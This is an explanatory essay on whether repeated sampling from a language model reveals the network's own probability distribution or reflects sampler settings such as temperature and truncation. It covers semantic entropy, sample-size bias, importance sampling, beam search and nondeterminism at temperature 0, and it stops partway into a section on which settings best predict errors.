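# Whether sampling from a language model reads out its distribution or imposes an external procedure

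## What the network computes and what the sampler does

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. After the question "What is the capital of France?", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and the rest is spread over thousands of other continuations. A separate and much simpler program, the sampler, produces the written answer by picking one continuation at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers.

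Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question ten or twenty times and measuring how much the answers vary. The method needs no list of correct answers, and it works on commercial models that return only text. The variation could be a property of the model, or it could result from the tester's choices about how strongly to favour likely continuations, how many answers to collect and which formula to apply to them. Telling these apart requires knowing which steps the network performs and which the sampler performs.

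### From text to logits and back

Models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a numerical ID. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024), a philosophical study from Google Research, describes the steps. The network maps each input token to a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each of which refines them using information from the other tokens. A last layer turns the result into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative and means little by itself, but a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

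The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to 1. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long, and the network computes logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for them and logits so low for all other tokens that their exponentials are negligible. The exponentials for A, B and C are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the next-token distribution gives them probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

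Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign changed. For A, B and C, it is about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if A had all the probability and 1.10 if the three answers were equally likely.

No step so far is random. The same weights and input give the same logits, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and A has a probability of 0.6 after a single pass whether or not anyone then draws a token.

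The sampler draws the next token at random, with each token's chance proportional to its probability. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates the sampling loop with the context "So long and thanks for", where the most likely next words are "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33). The sampler draws "all" and appends it to the text. The network then computes a new distribution from the longer text, and the sampler draws again.

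Within one step, the network computes a distribution and separate code draws a token from it. That token is then added to the network's input, so from the second token on, the network is working on text that the sampler has partly chosen. If the sampler had drawn "the", the next distribution would have been different. A one-token answer avoids this complication, which makes A, B and C a convenient example, but one that makes the separation between network and sampler look somewhat cleaner than it is for longer answers.

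### The settings

Temperature, written *T*, is a number by which the sampling code divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here *x* is a logit and *p* is the resulting probability. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which sharpens the distribution. At *T* = 0.5 the three logits double, the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. As *T* approaches 0, the sampler picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At *T* = 1, dividing by *T* leaves the logits unchanged. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes this setting as the model's unmodified learned distribution, though whether that makes 1 the model's own temperature is debatable.

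Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches *p*. Engineers introduced such methods because a vocabulary has many very unlikely tokens, and occasionally picking one can derail the text. In the example, top-k with *k* = 2 discards C, and so does top-p with *p* = 0.8. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities, so A rises to 0.67 and B to 0.33. Unmodified sampling means drawing at temperature 1 with no truncation.

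| Step | What performs it | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logits from the input tokens | The network | The prompt |
| Dividing logits by the temperature | Sampling code | *T* |
| Softmax | The network's last layer in some descriptions, usually sampling code in practice | Nothing |
| Truncation | Sampling code | *k*, *p* |
| Drawing a token | Sampling code with a random number generator | The random seed |
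| Appending the token and running the network again | Sampling code | When to stop |
| Turning a set of answers into one number | The analyst's code | The number of answers and the formula |

The softmax can be counted as part of either the network or the sampler. Keeling and Street place it in the network's final layer, but in most software the code that draws the token also applies the softmax, because it must first divide the logits by the temperature. At *T* = 1, the result is the same either way.

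### From many answers to one number

Sampling dispersion is how much answers vary when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly. Reporting it as a number requires an aggregation rule, and there are several. Suppose ten draws in the example give A seven times, B twice and C once. The share of the most common answer is 0.7, the entropy of the shares is about 0.80 nats, and the number of distinct answers is 3. Keeling and Street illustrate the most direct reading with a question about who directed *Fight Club*. If a model returns "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the analyst infers a confidence of about 95%. If it returns him in 40 trials and two other directors in 25 and 35, the analyst infers about 40%.

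Calibration is a different property from dispersion. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a classifier should be right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. So nobody can tell from A's 0.6 alone whether the model is calibrated. One would have to gather many questions on which the leading answer had a probability of 0.6 and check whether about 60% of those answers were right.

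Post-hoc recalibration starts from that marking. If only 45% of the answers given 0.6 confidence were right, an engineer can fit a function that maps 0.6 to 0.45 and apply it to every later confidence value. The model's weights don't change, and the correction comes entirely from labelled examples. Temperature scaling can serve as the fitted function, so the symbol *T* appears in both recalibration and sampling but has a different purpose in each.

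### Where semantic entropy came from

The best-known measure of dispersion is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A model can spread its probability over different wordings of the same answer, and semantic entropy counts those wordings as one. Their example is the capital of France. If the probabilities are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" and 0.1 for "London", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, even though the model is less uncertain about the answer. Semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because the two ways of saying Paris count as one answer with probability 0.9.

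The analyst first samples a set of answers. A second, smaller model then compares them in pairs and groups two answers together if, given the question, each implies the other. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this on four openly available OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the 30-billion-parameter model's sampled answers had on average 1.89 distinct meanings when its answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 and counting the distinct meanings scored 0.79, so the count alone captured most of the signal on this benchmark.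 The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, with semantic entropy at 0.77 and counting at 0.66.

A year later, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its current form and applied it to what the researchers call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The paper also introduced a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group instead of the model's probabilities, so it works when a company returns only text.

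Farquhar and colleagues state that the method cannot detect errors a model makes consistently. If A is false but has probability 0.99, repeated sampling will show almost no variation.

Their models (LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral) are now outdated, but the procedure is still in use. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) use it to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. Their variant takes less compute than the original. They extract a short answer from each sample and count how often each answer appears, and they warn the reader that they still call this "semantic entropy".

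### Two views of the number

On one view, the network has already fixed the distribution and sampling only reveals it. If the weights and the prompt give output A a probability of 0.6, draws estimate that figure, and more draws estimate it better. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy this way, as a quantity that a single given model defines and the researcher tries to estimate accurately. The tree in Herbold and Lemmerich's *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) illustrates the view. Each node is a partial text, and each branch carries the probability of its next token. Every branch has its probability before a sampler follows any of them.

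On the other view, the number is a construct because it depends on settings that a user chose. Keeling and Street raise the worry that a model's degrees of confidence, if it has any, should lie in its weights, whereas the user sets the temperature from outside, and each value yields a different distribution of answers. Truncation has a similar problem, since top-p sampling with *p* close to 0 would make almost any model look consistent. Herbold and Lemmerich go further and hold that changing the temperature in effect gives you a different language model. They conclude that an analyst must state which parts of the process are fixed and which vary.

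Published practice gives this second view some support. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, and report that such details make little difference. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) uses ten draws at temperature 0.7. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 and noted that earlier work had used 1. For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) finds that temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0 work best and that taking more than about 15 samples helps little.

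In those last two comparisons, however, the "best" setting was the one whose score better separated right answers from wrong ones. A setting can do that without representing the network's computed distribution more accurately. The spread of recommended temperatures therefore shows that users tune the temperature for usefulness, but not that there was nothing to measure before they tuned it.

The dispute runs together three questions that have separate answers:

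- **Does the measured object exist before sampling?** For the one-token example it does, since a single pass of the network yields 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For answers of a sentence or more no single pass computes the corresponding figures, and the case needs more care.
- **Do the settings distort it?** They can. At temperature 0.5 the share of A in a long run of draws approaches 0.78, however many draws one takes. That is compatible with there being a 0.6 to distort.
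- **Is it a belief?** The 0.6 is a probability that a certain token comes next. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, for example that A is the right answer, and it takes a further argument to get from the token to the proposition.

The network's logits define a distribution over the next token, and the sampler's temperature setting can change that distribution before a token is drawn. People who point to the logits and people who point to the temperature can therefore both be right, but neither observation establishes whether the probabilities represent the model's beliefs.

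The belief question matters because, as Keeling and Street point out, people who develop measures of a model's confidence often give honesty as their reason. In 2021, Askell and colleagues asked that a model be honest about its internal state as well as accurate about the world. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an honest system must faithfully evaluate its confidence in its own knowledge. Calibration alone is not enough for this kind of honesty because, as Lin and colleagues observed in 2022, a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

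Suppose a system tells its user it is 60% sure of A. If an engineer has adjusted the figure so that answers given with it are correct 60% of the time, the user has good reason to rely on it. Calling the statement honest makes the further claim that the model has a degree of confidence and that the figure reflects it. Without such a state, the figure may still be accurate, but it does not reflect anything the model believes.

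## Random draws and sample count: what repetition adds

If an analyst repeats the example question with unmodified sampling, each draw has a 0.6 chance of being A, regardless of the earlier draws. By the law of large numbers, the share of A approaches 0.6 as the number of draws grows.

This also holds for answers longer than one token. The sampler builds a response one token at a time, so its chance of producing a particular text is the product of the probabilities the network computed for each token in turn. Each complete response is an independent draw from one fixed distribution over texts. The number of draws affects only the error in estimating that distribution, whereas a different temperature changes the distribution itself.

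### The size of the error

The standard error of a share is roughly its typical distance from the true probability. For an answer with probability *p* and a sample of *n* draws, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For A, this error is 0.15 at 10 draws and 0.07 at 50. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. An error of 0.15 is large in practice. In about a third of sets of ten draws, A appears at most four times or at least eight, so two analysts asking the same model the same question could report confidences of 0.4 and 0.8.

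Unlikely answers often don't appear in a sample. If answer C has a 10% probability, the chance that ten draws all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's probability is well below 1/*n*, its share of *n* draws is almost always exactly 0, so the sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

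The obvious way to estimate entropy is to put the sample shares into the entropy formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. With a single draw, one answer has the whole share, so the estimate is 0 whatever the model's distribution. With two draws, the estimate is 0 if they agree and 0.69 nats if they differ. In the example they agree 46% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.37 nats, while the true entropy is 0.90.

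With more draws the shortfall shrinks to about

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

where *K* is the number of possible answers. For *K* = 3 and *n* = 10 that is 0.1 nats. The earlier set of seven As, two Bs and one C, with its entropy of 0.80, was therefore a typical one. At 50 draws the shortfall is only 0.02. Analysts can't simply add the missing amount back, because with free-form questions they rarely know *K*.

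### Where the randomness comes from

A network's answers can vary even if the network itself does not behave randomly. The Gumbel-max method, a standard technique for drawing from a softmax distribution, shows how. For each token, a program picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1, converts it to noise with the formula *g* = −ln(−ln *u*), and adds the noise to the token's logit. The program then outputs the token with the largest total.

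In the example, the logits of A, B and C are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. If the program picks 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for *u*, the noise terms are −0.48, 0.37 and 2.25. Adding these to the logits gives 1.31, 1.47 and 2.25, so the output is C, which has the highest total. If the program had picked 0.5 for all three, the noise terms would have been equal and the output would have been A.

Over many repetitions, A's share of the wins approaches 60%, because picking the largest total is equivalent to picking the winner of a race. Each token's finishing time is −ln *u*, which behaves like a random waiting time, divided by the exponential of the token's logit. The exponentials (6, 3 and 1) therefore act as speeds. For waiting times of this kind, a token's chance of finishing first is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds. This is the softmax formula, and here it gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

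Someone could generate all the noise before writing the question and store it in a table. Nothing after that would be random, because the network turns text into logits, the program adds numbers from the table, and the same question with the same part of the table always gives the same answer. All the randomness is in the table, which contains no information about the question or the network.

The spread of answers depends on the logits as well as the table. The noise has the same distribution for every question, so if the leading answer is drawn 60% of the time on one question and 99% on another, the difference must come from the logits. The user controls the scale of the noise, and multiplying every *g* by *T* has the same effect as sampling at temperature *T*. But at a fixed scale, differences in spread between questions come from what the network computed.

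### What ten samples miss

Work on semantic entropy usually draws ten samples per question. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice biases discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the share of samples in each meaning group. Nobody knows the true value for a real model and question, so they substituted semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and the model's token probabilities.

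The ten-sample estimates were on average lower than this reference across five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, but the size of the error varied widely between question sets. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the plug-in estimate had a mean squared error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the mean squared error was 1.79, or a typical error of about 1.3. An error that large could make a very uncertain model look only moderately uncertain. The number of acceptable answers doesn't by itself predict the error. Gemma-3's mean squared error was only 0.35 on POTATO, a small set in which a question can have as many as 722 right answers.

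Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers must estimate how many species live in an area from a sample that has missed some of them. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The Good-Turing estimate of the number of possible answers is

$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

where *k* is the number of distinct answers in the sample and *f₁* is the number that appear exactly once. Seven As, two Bs and one C give 3.3, close to the true 3. But a set of seven As and three Bs contains no answer that appears only once, so the estimate is 2 and the formula gives no hint that C exists. To reduce this weakness, McCabe and colleagues also compute an estimate from how strongly each pair of answers implies one another, and normally take the larger of the two. They then use the result to adjust the entropy upwards.

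The adjusted estimate had the lowest error of the three discrete estimators McCabe and colleagues compared, for all five models on all four datasets. For Gemma-3 on BioASQ, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69, which still leaves a typical error of about 0.8. They found that the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities also gives estimates that are too low, which makes sense, because an answer that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the total.

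The effect also appears in a larger model. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve 175 programming problems at temperature 1 and grouped the resulting programs by behaviour. With the same model and problems, average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 samples per problem to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly up to 50. If the logarithms are natural, entropy estimated from 5 samples cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61, so 5 samples could not have produced the value of 2.23. Dai and colleagues ran this test to choose a sample size, and chose 30 as a compromise between precision and cost.

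At 5 or 10 samples, then, the reported entropy depends on the sample size as well as the model, so entropies from papers that use different sample sizes aren't directly comparable. Ranking questions from most to least certain is safer, because only differences in the shortfall between questions can change the order. By the formula given earlier, the shortfall grows with the number of answers the model might give, so it tends to bring the entropies of the most uncertain questions closer together.

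Drawing more samples does not make the most common answer correct. On one problem that Dai and colleagues describe, GPT-4o produced a correct program with probability 0.07 and its most common wrong program with probability 0.23. Ten samples would contain no correct program about 48% of the time. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain some, but they would also provide stronger evidence that the wrong program was the model's most likely output.

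### Other ways to reach the same distribution

If the 0.6 belongs to the network, an analyst should be able to recover it with a procedure quite unlike ordinary sampling, such as importance sampling. Suppose the sampler picks A, B and C equally often, regardless of the network's probabilities. The analyst weights each draw by its probability under the network divided by its probability under the sampler, which is 1.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C. A turns up in a third of the draws, and a third of 1.8 is 0.6.

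Ten draws from this sampler miss C less than 2% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary sampling. The standard error for C falls from 0.09 to 0.04, but the standard error for A rises from 0.15 to 0.27. Sampling this way is pointless in such a small example, because one pass of the network already gives the probabilities. It becomes useful with longer responses, where an analyst can compute the probability of any one text but can't list them all.

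*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) applies the idea to semantic entropy. In one prompt, Park and Cho ask the model for a way to measure the Hubble constant, a question with several good answers. While the model writes a new response, a second model checks how close its meaning is to responses already drawn, and the sampler lowers the probability of tokens that lead towards a repeat. This makes the sampled answers more varied than they would be without steering. Park and Cho weight the answers to correct for the steering when they compute the entropy. They report that on four question-answering benchmarks the method found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples and matched or beat the alternatives. The weights become erratic when the steering is strong, so they add a further correction to reduce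 the variance.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their method looks even less like ordinary generation. Their program cuts a finished story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. They then use weights to convert the results into probabilities under the original model.

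Wu and Hilton checked such estimates against probabilities they had established with about four billion random prompts. Their setting differs from repeated sampling of one question, because the model ran at temperature 0 and only the prompt varied. They selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. Ordinary sampling with about 65,000 model calls would almost never have produced these outputs. Importance sampling gave much better estimates with the same number of calls.

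An analyst can also avoid random draws. Beam search keeps the *M* most likely partial texts at each step and drops the rest, which leaves *M* different answers with known probabilities. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) weights each answer by its probability to measure how far a given answer differs from the alternatives. If answers count only as the same or different, this measure is one minus the given answer's probability. In the A, B and C example, a beam of width 3 recovers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly. A beam of width 2 loses C and gives 0.67 and 0.33, the same distortion that top-k truncation produced.

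Beam search thus replaces random error with a fixed bias, and Fadeeva and colleagues work out when the exchange pays. The average over *M* random draws is right in expectation, and its mean squared error is the variance divided by *M*. They prove that the beam does better whenever its answers together hold more than

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

of the model's probability, which for *M* = 10 is 0.842. With a Gemma model and 2,000 trivia questions, 22.7% of cases met this condition, and the proportion was highest for very short answers. The condition guarantees an advantage but isn't necessary for one. Over six datasets, they report, the beam versions were also better at identifying poor answers.

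One of their examples shows how little five draws can reveal. Asked for the capital of Victoria, Australia, a model answers "Canberra" five times out of five. Beam search gives that answer a probability of 0.90, so five draws would all produce it 59% of the time. This measures the model's confidence more precisely than the five draws do, but the answer is still wrong, because the capital is Melbourne.

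Fadeeva and colleagues also found that 30–50% of the samples for short answers were duplicates, which they regard as wasted computation. They are right if the analyst can see token probabilities, since a second "Canberra" adds nothing to a known probability of 0.90. Someone who sees only text needs the repeats to estimate that probability, and cannot use the beam and reweighting methods.

If independent draws, steered draws with weights and a search with no randomness all give the same quantity, it can't be an artefact of any one of them. This is a good reason to attribute the distribution to the network. However, all these methods take the model's unmodified probabilities as the standard. If an analyst put the temperature-0.5 probabilities into the weights instead, every method would converge on 0.78 for A. The agreement therefore establishes that the distribution doesn't depend on how anyone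 draws from it, but not why temperature 1 should be the standard.

Changing the sampling procedure changes the result unless the samples are weighted to correct for it. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) compares ordinary generation with a method that branches into several lines of reasoning. On a set of coding problems, branching raised average semantic entropy from 0.548 to 0.709, while token-level entropy fell from 0.455 to 0.399. Without a correction for the branching, the 0.709 reflects both the model and the branching method, so the rise does not show that the model itself became more uncertain.

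### Variation at temperature 0

Repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though the sampler always takes the top token and so should produce the same output each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different responses. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

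The cause is that computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up long sums. The same batch gives the same result every time, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times.

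When the researchers rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slowed generation, in one test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors also affect whether outputs are identical, and that in models that reason at length, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

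This variation is a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. Rounding can change the top token only when two candidates are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny error can reverse their order, but how often this happens depends on server traffic and need not be close to half the time. In the Feynman test, the two continuations must have been nearly tied where they diverged, yet the split was 992 to 8. Random draws at temperature 1 would have divided much more evenly. At that temperature, a shift of 0.001 in a probability hardly matters, since the standard error from ten draws is around a hundred times as large.

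Joshi and colleagues object to the pursuit of determinism with the slogan "deterministic inference kills", and they call variability the heart of artificial cognition. They argue that a language model is a distribution over responses, and that an evaluation recording one fixed response per prompt hides most of that distribution. They report that single greedy runs miss failures that appear when testers reword a prompt, as well as rare unsafe responses that only repeated sampling reveals.

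That is a sound case against judging a model by one greedy response, but not against the repair that Thinking Machines Lab made. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from numerical accidents and want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty, not uncontrolled numerical noise, which consistent arithmetic helps to achieve. Their claim about cognition also fails to separate the distribution, which the network computes, from the random choice, which Gumbel-max can supply from a table. A greedy run doesn't show the distribution, but the logits still contain it. A server with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, set to temperature 1, would still return A, B and C in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

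## Temperature and truncation: whether one setting is the model's own

Whichever method an analyst uses, the estimated probability of A converges on 0.6 at temperature 1 and on 0.78 at temperature 0.5. If nothing favours one temperature over the others, 0.6 is no more the model's own probability for A than 0.78 is.

### What the settings do to the example

Dividing a logit by *T* has the same effect as raising its exponential to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 2, the exponentials 6, 3 and 1 therefore become 2.45, 1.73 and 1. Written in terms of the temperature-1 probabilities, the formula is

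$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}}$$

The table gives the results, with entropies in nats. The last column is for a second question, where the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers.

| Setting | A | B | C | Entropy | Entropy, tied question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| *T* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| *T* = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
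| *T* = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Top-p at 0.9 removes C because A and B together already reach 0.9.

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens within one question, so A stays ahead of B, but it can change which question looks more uncertain. At *T* = 1 the question with three answers looks more uncertain than the tied one. At *T* = 0.5 it looks less uncertain, because tied answers stay equally likely at every temperature. Top-p at 0.9 causes the same reversal. Someone with time to check only the more uncertain answer by hand would therefore check a different one depending on the setting.

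The top-p row matters because researchers often combine temperature 1 with mild truncation. Farquhar and colleagues sampled this way, as did Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) in *UMPIRE*, a study of models that answer questions about images, audio and video. Papers tend to describe this as sampling at temperature 1, but in the example truncation lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.64.

### The case for temperature 1

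Keeling and Street object that temperature and truncation are outside factors that can distort any signal of confidence the model's weights encode. Their objection applies to the confidence a model states when asked, as well as to confidence estimated by repeated sampling, because the sampler also draws a reply such as "99%" token by token. Temperature also affects confidence that an analyst reads directly from the probability of a "Yes" token, if the software has already applied the temperature to that probability.

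Keeling and Street then answer their own objection by arguing that one temperature, the one developers used in training (typically 1), is not arbitrary. Training adjusted the weights by trial and error until the probabilities at that temperature fitted the text. By the same reasoning, the non-distorting form of truncation is top-p with *p* = 1, which removes no tokens.

The way models are trained on text strengthens this reply. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns, at temperature 1, to the actual next token. Suppose that in some kind of context the next token is A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A network whose logits give exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. Doubling the logits would change the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and raise the loss to 1.02. Halving them would raise the loss to 0.94.

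The network could fix such an error of scale without learning anything new about language. Its last layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, so scaling the matrix by a constant scales every logit by the same constant. If another scale gave a lower loss, training could easily reach it. A base model that has finished training should therefore have logits that no single rescaling would improve, at least on average over its training text.

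The loss also counts against truncation. Top-p at 0.9 gives C a probability of 0, so the loss on a passage where C comes next would be infinite. Training on this loss can't produce a model that rules out tokens that occur in its data.

The argument supports sampling at the same temperature used in training, which need not be 1. If developers had trained the network with a temperature of 2 throughout, it would have learned logits twice as large, and 2 would be the right setting for sampling.

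The argument also concerns only the average over the training set. A model's logits could be too large for questions about chemistry and too small for recipes, with errors that cancel overall. The model can therefore look overconfident on a particular set of questions even if training fitted temperature 1. An engineer can correct for this by fitting a temperature to labelled answers, but then the labels determine the value.

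Engineers have a good reason to truncate anyway. If 1% of the probability at every step lies on tokens that would derail the text, a 200-token response avoids all of them only 13% of the time. This explains why unmodified sampling can produce poor long responses, but it isn't evidence that the network gave those tokens less than 1%.

### Models trained with rewards

The argument is weaker for post-trained models, which are the ones most people use. Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses the same loss as training on text, so the argument still applies, with the example answers in place of the original text. In reward training, the trainer instead samples responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

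Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.6 with the original logits and 0.78 if they double, and it approaches 1 as they grow. Scaling up the logits keeps increasing the reward, whereas it increased the loss on text once the logits were too large. Trainers often limit this growth by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but the penalty measures only the distance from that model, not how well the probabilities match how often an answer is true or a token follows.

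The developer must also choose a temperature for sampling responses during reward training. Suppose it trains on text at temperature 1 and then samples at 0.7 during reward training. Keeling and Street's rule is to use the training temperature, but this model has two. If the developer also divides the logits by 0.7 when computing the updates, the rewards shape the distribution at 0.7, and the distribution at 1 is a flatter version that the rewards never acted on directly. An outsider can't apply the rule unless the developer publishes the temperature.

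Temperature 1 is easier to justify as a base model's own setting than as a chat model's. At temperature 1, the sampler still leaves a chat model's logits unchanged, which makes it a sensible default for comparing questions. But we can't assume that the chat model's training would have corrected the scale of its logits if it had been wrong.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole responses

Another reason to prefer temperature 1 applies to every model, however its developers trained it. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, but it can make a likely response less likely, contrary to how people often describe it.

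Suppose a response starts with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). A response that starts with X continues with *a* or *b* (0.5 each), and one that starts with Y always continues with *c*. The most likely response is Y*c*, at 0.40, while X*a* and X*b* have 0.30 each.

At *T* = 0.5 the sampler squares the probabilities of X and Y and rescales them, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. *a* and *b* remain equally likely after X, and *c* remains certain after Y. Y*c* therefore goes from the most likely response to the least likely, falling to 0.31 while the other two rise to 0.35 each. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses would instead have made Y*c* more likely, which is the effect people expect from lowering the temperature.

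| Response | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5, applied to each token | Whole-response probabilities squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X*a* | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| X*b* | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Y*c* | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Entropy | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The entropy of the responses even rises slightly at the lower temperature, although no single token has become less predictable.

The difference comes from where the rescaling happens. For a response *s* with tokens *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, sampling at temperature *T* gives a probability of

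$$q(s) = \prod_t \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{<t})^{1/T}}{Z(s_{<t})}, \qquad Z(s_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid s_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where *s*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text before token *t* and *v* runs over the vocabulary. Rescaling whole responses would divide them all by one shared constant. The sampler instead divides by a separate *Z* at each step, and *Z* depends on the text so far. At *T* = 0.5 it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 after X and 1 after Y. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of X*a* and X*b*, so they gain from passing through a step at which the model was undecided.

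At *T* = 1 every *Z* equals 1, and applying temperature to tokens gives the same distribution as applying it to whole responses, for any model. An analyst who samples at another temperature must say which of the two was used. Ordinary samplers apply temperature only to tokens, so sampling at *T* = 0.5 does not simply sharpen the model's distribution over responses at *T* = 1.

The effect on answers can also differ. If X*a* and X*b* are two wordings of the same answer, that answer has a probability of 0.60 at *T* = 1. Applying *T* = 0.5 to each token raises this to 0.69, while squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 0.53.

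Truncation also compounds from token to token. Top-p at 0.9 keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step, but after ten steps the responses that remain possible may hold as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original probability.

### Which settings predict errors best

Researchers have mostly compared settings by how well the resulting scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The best temperature differs from study to study.

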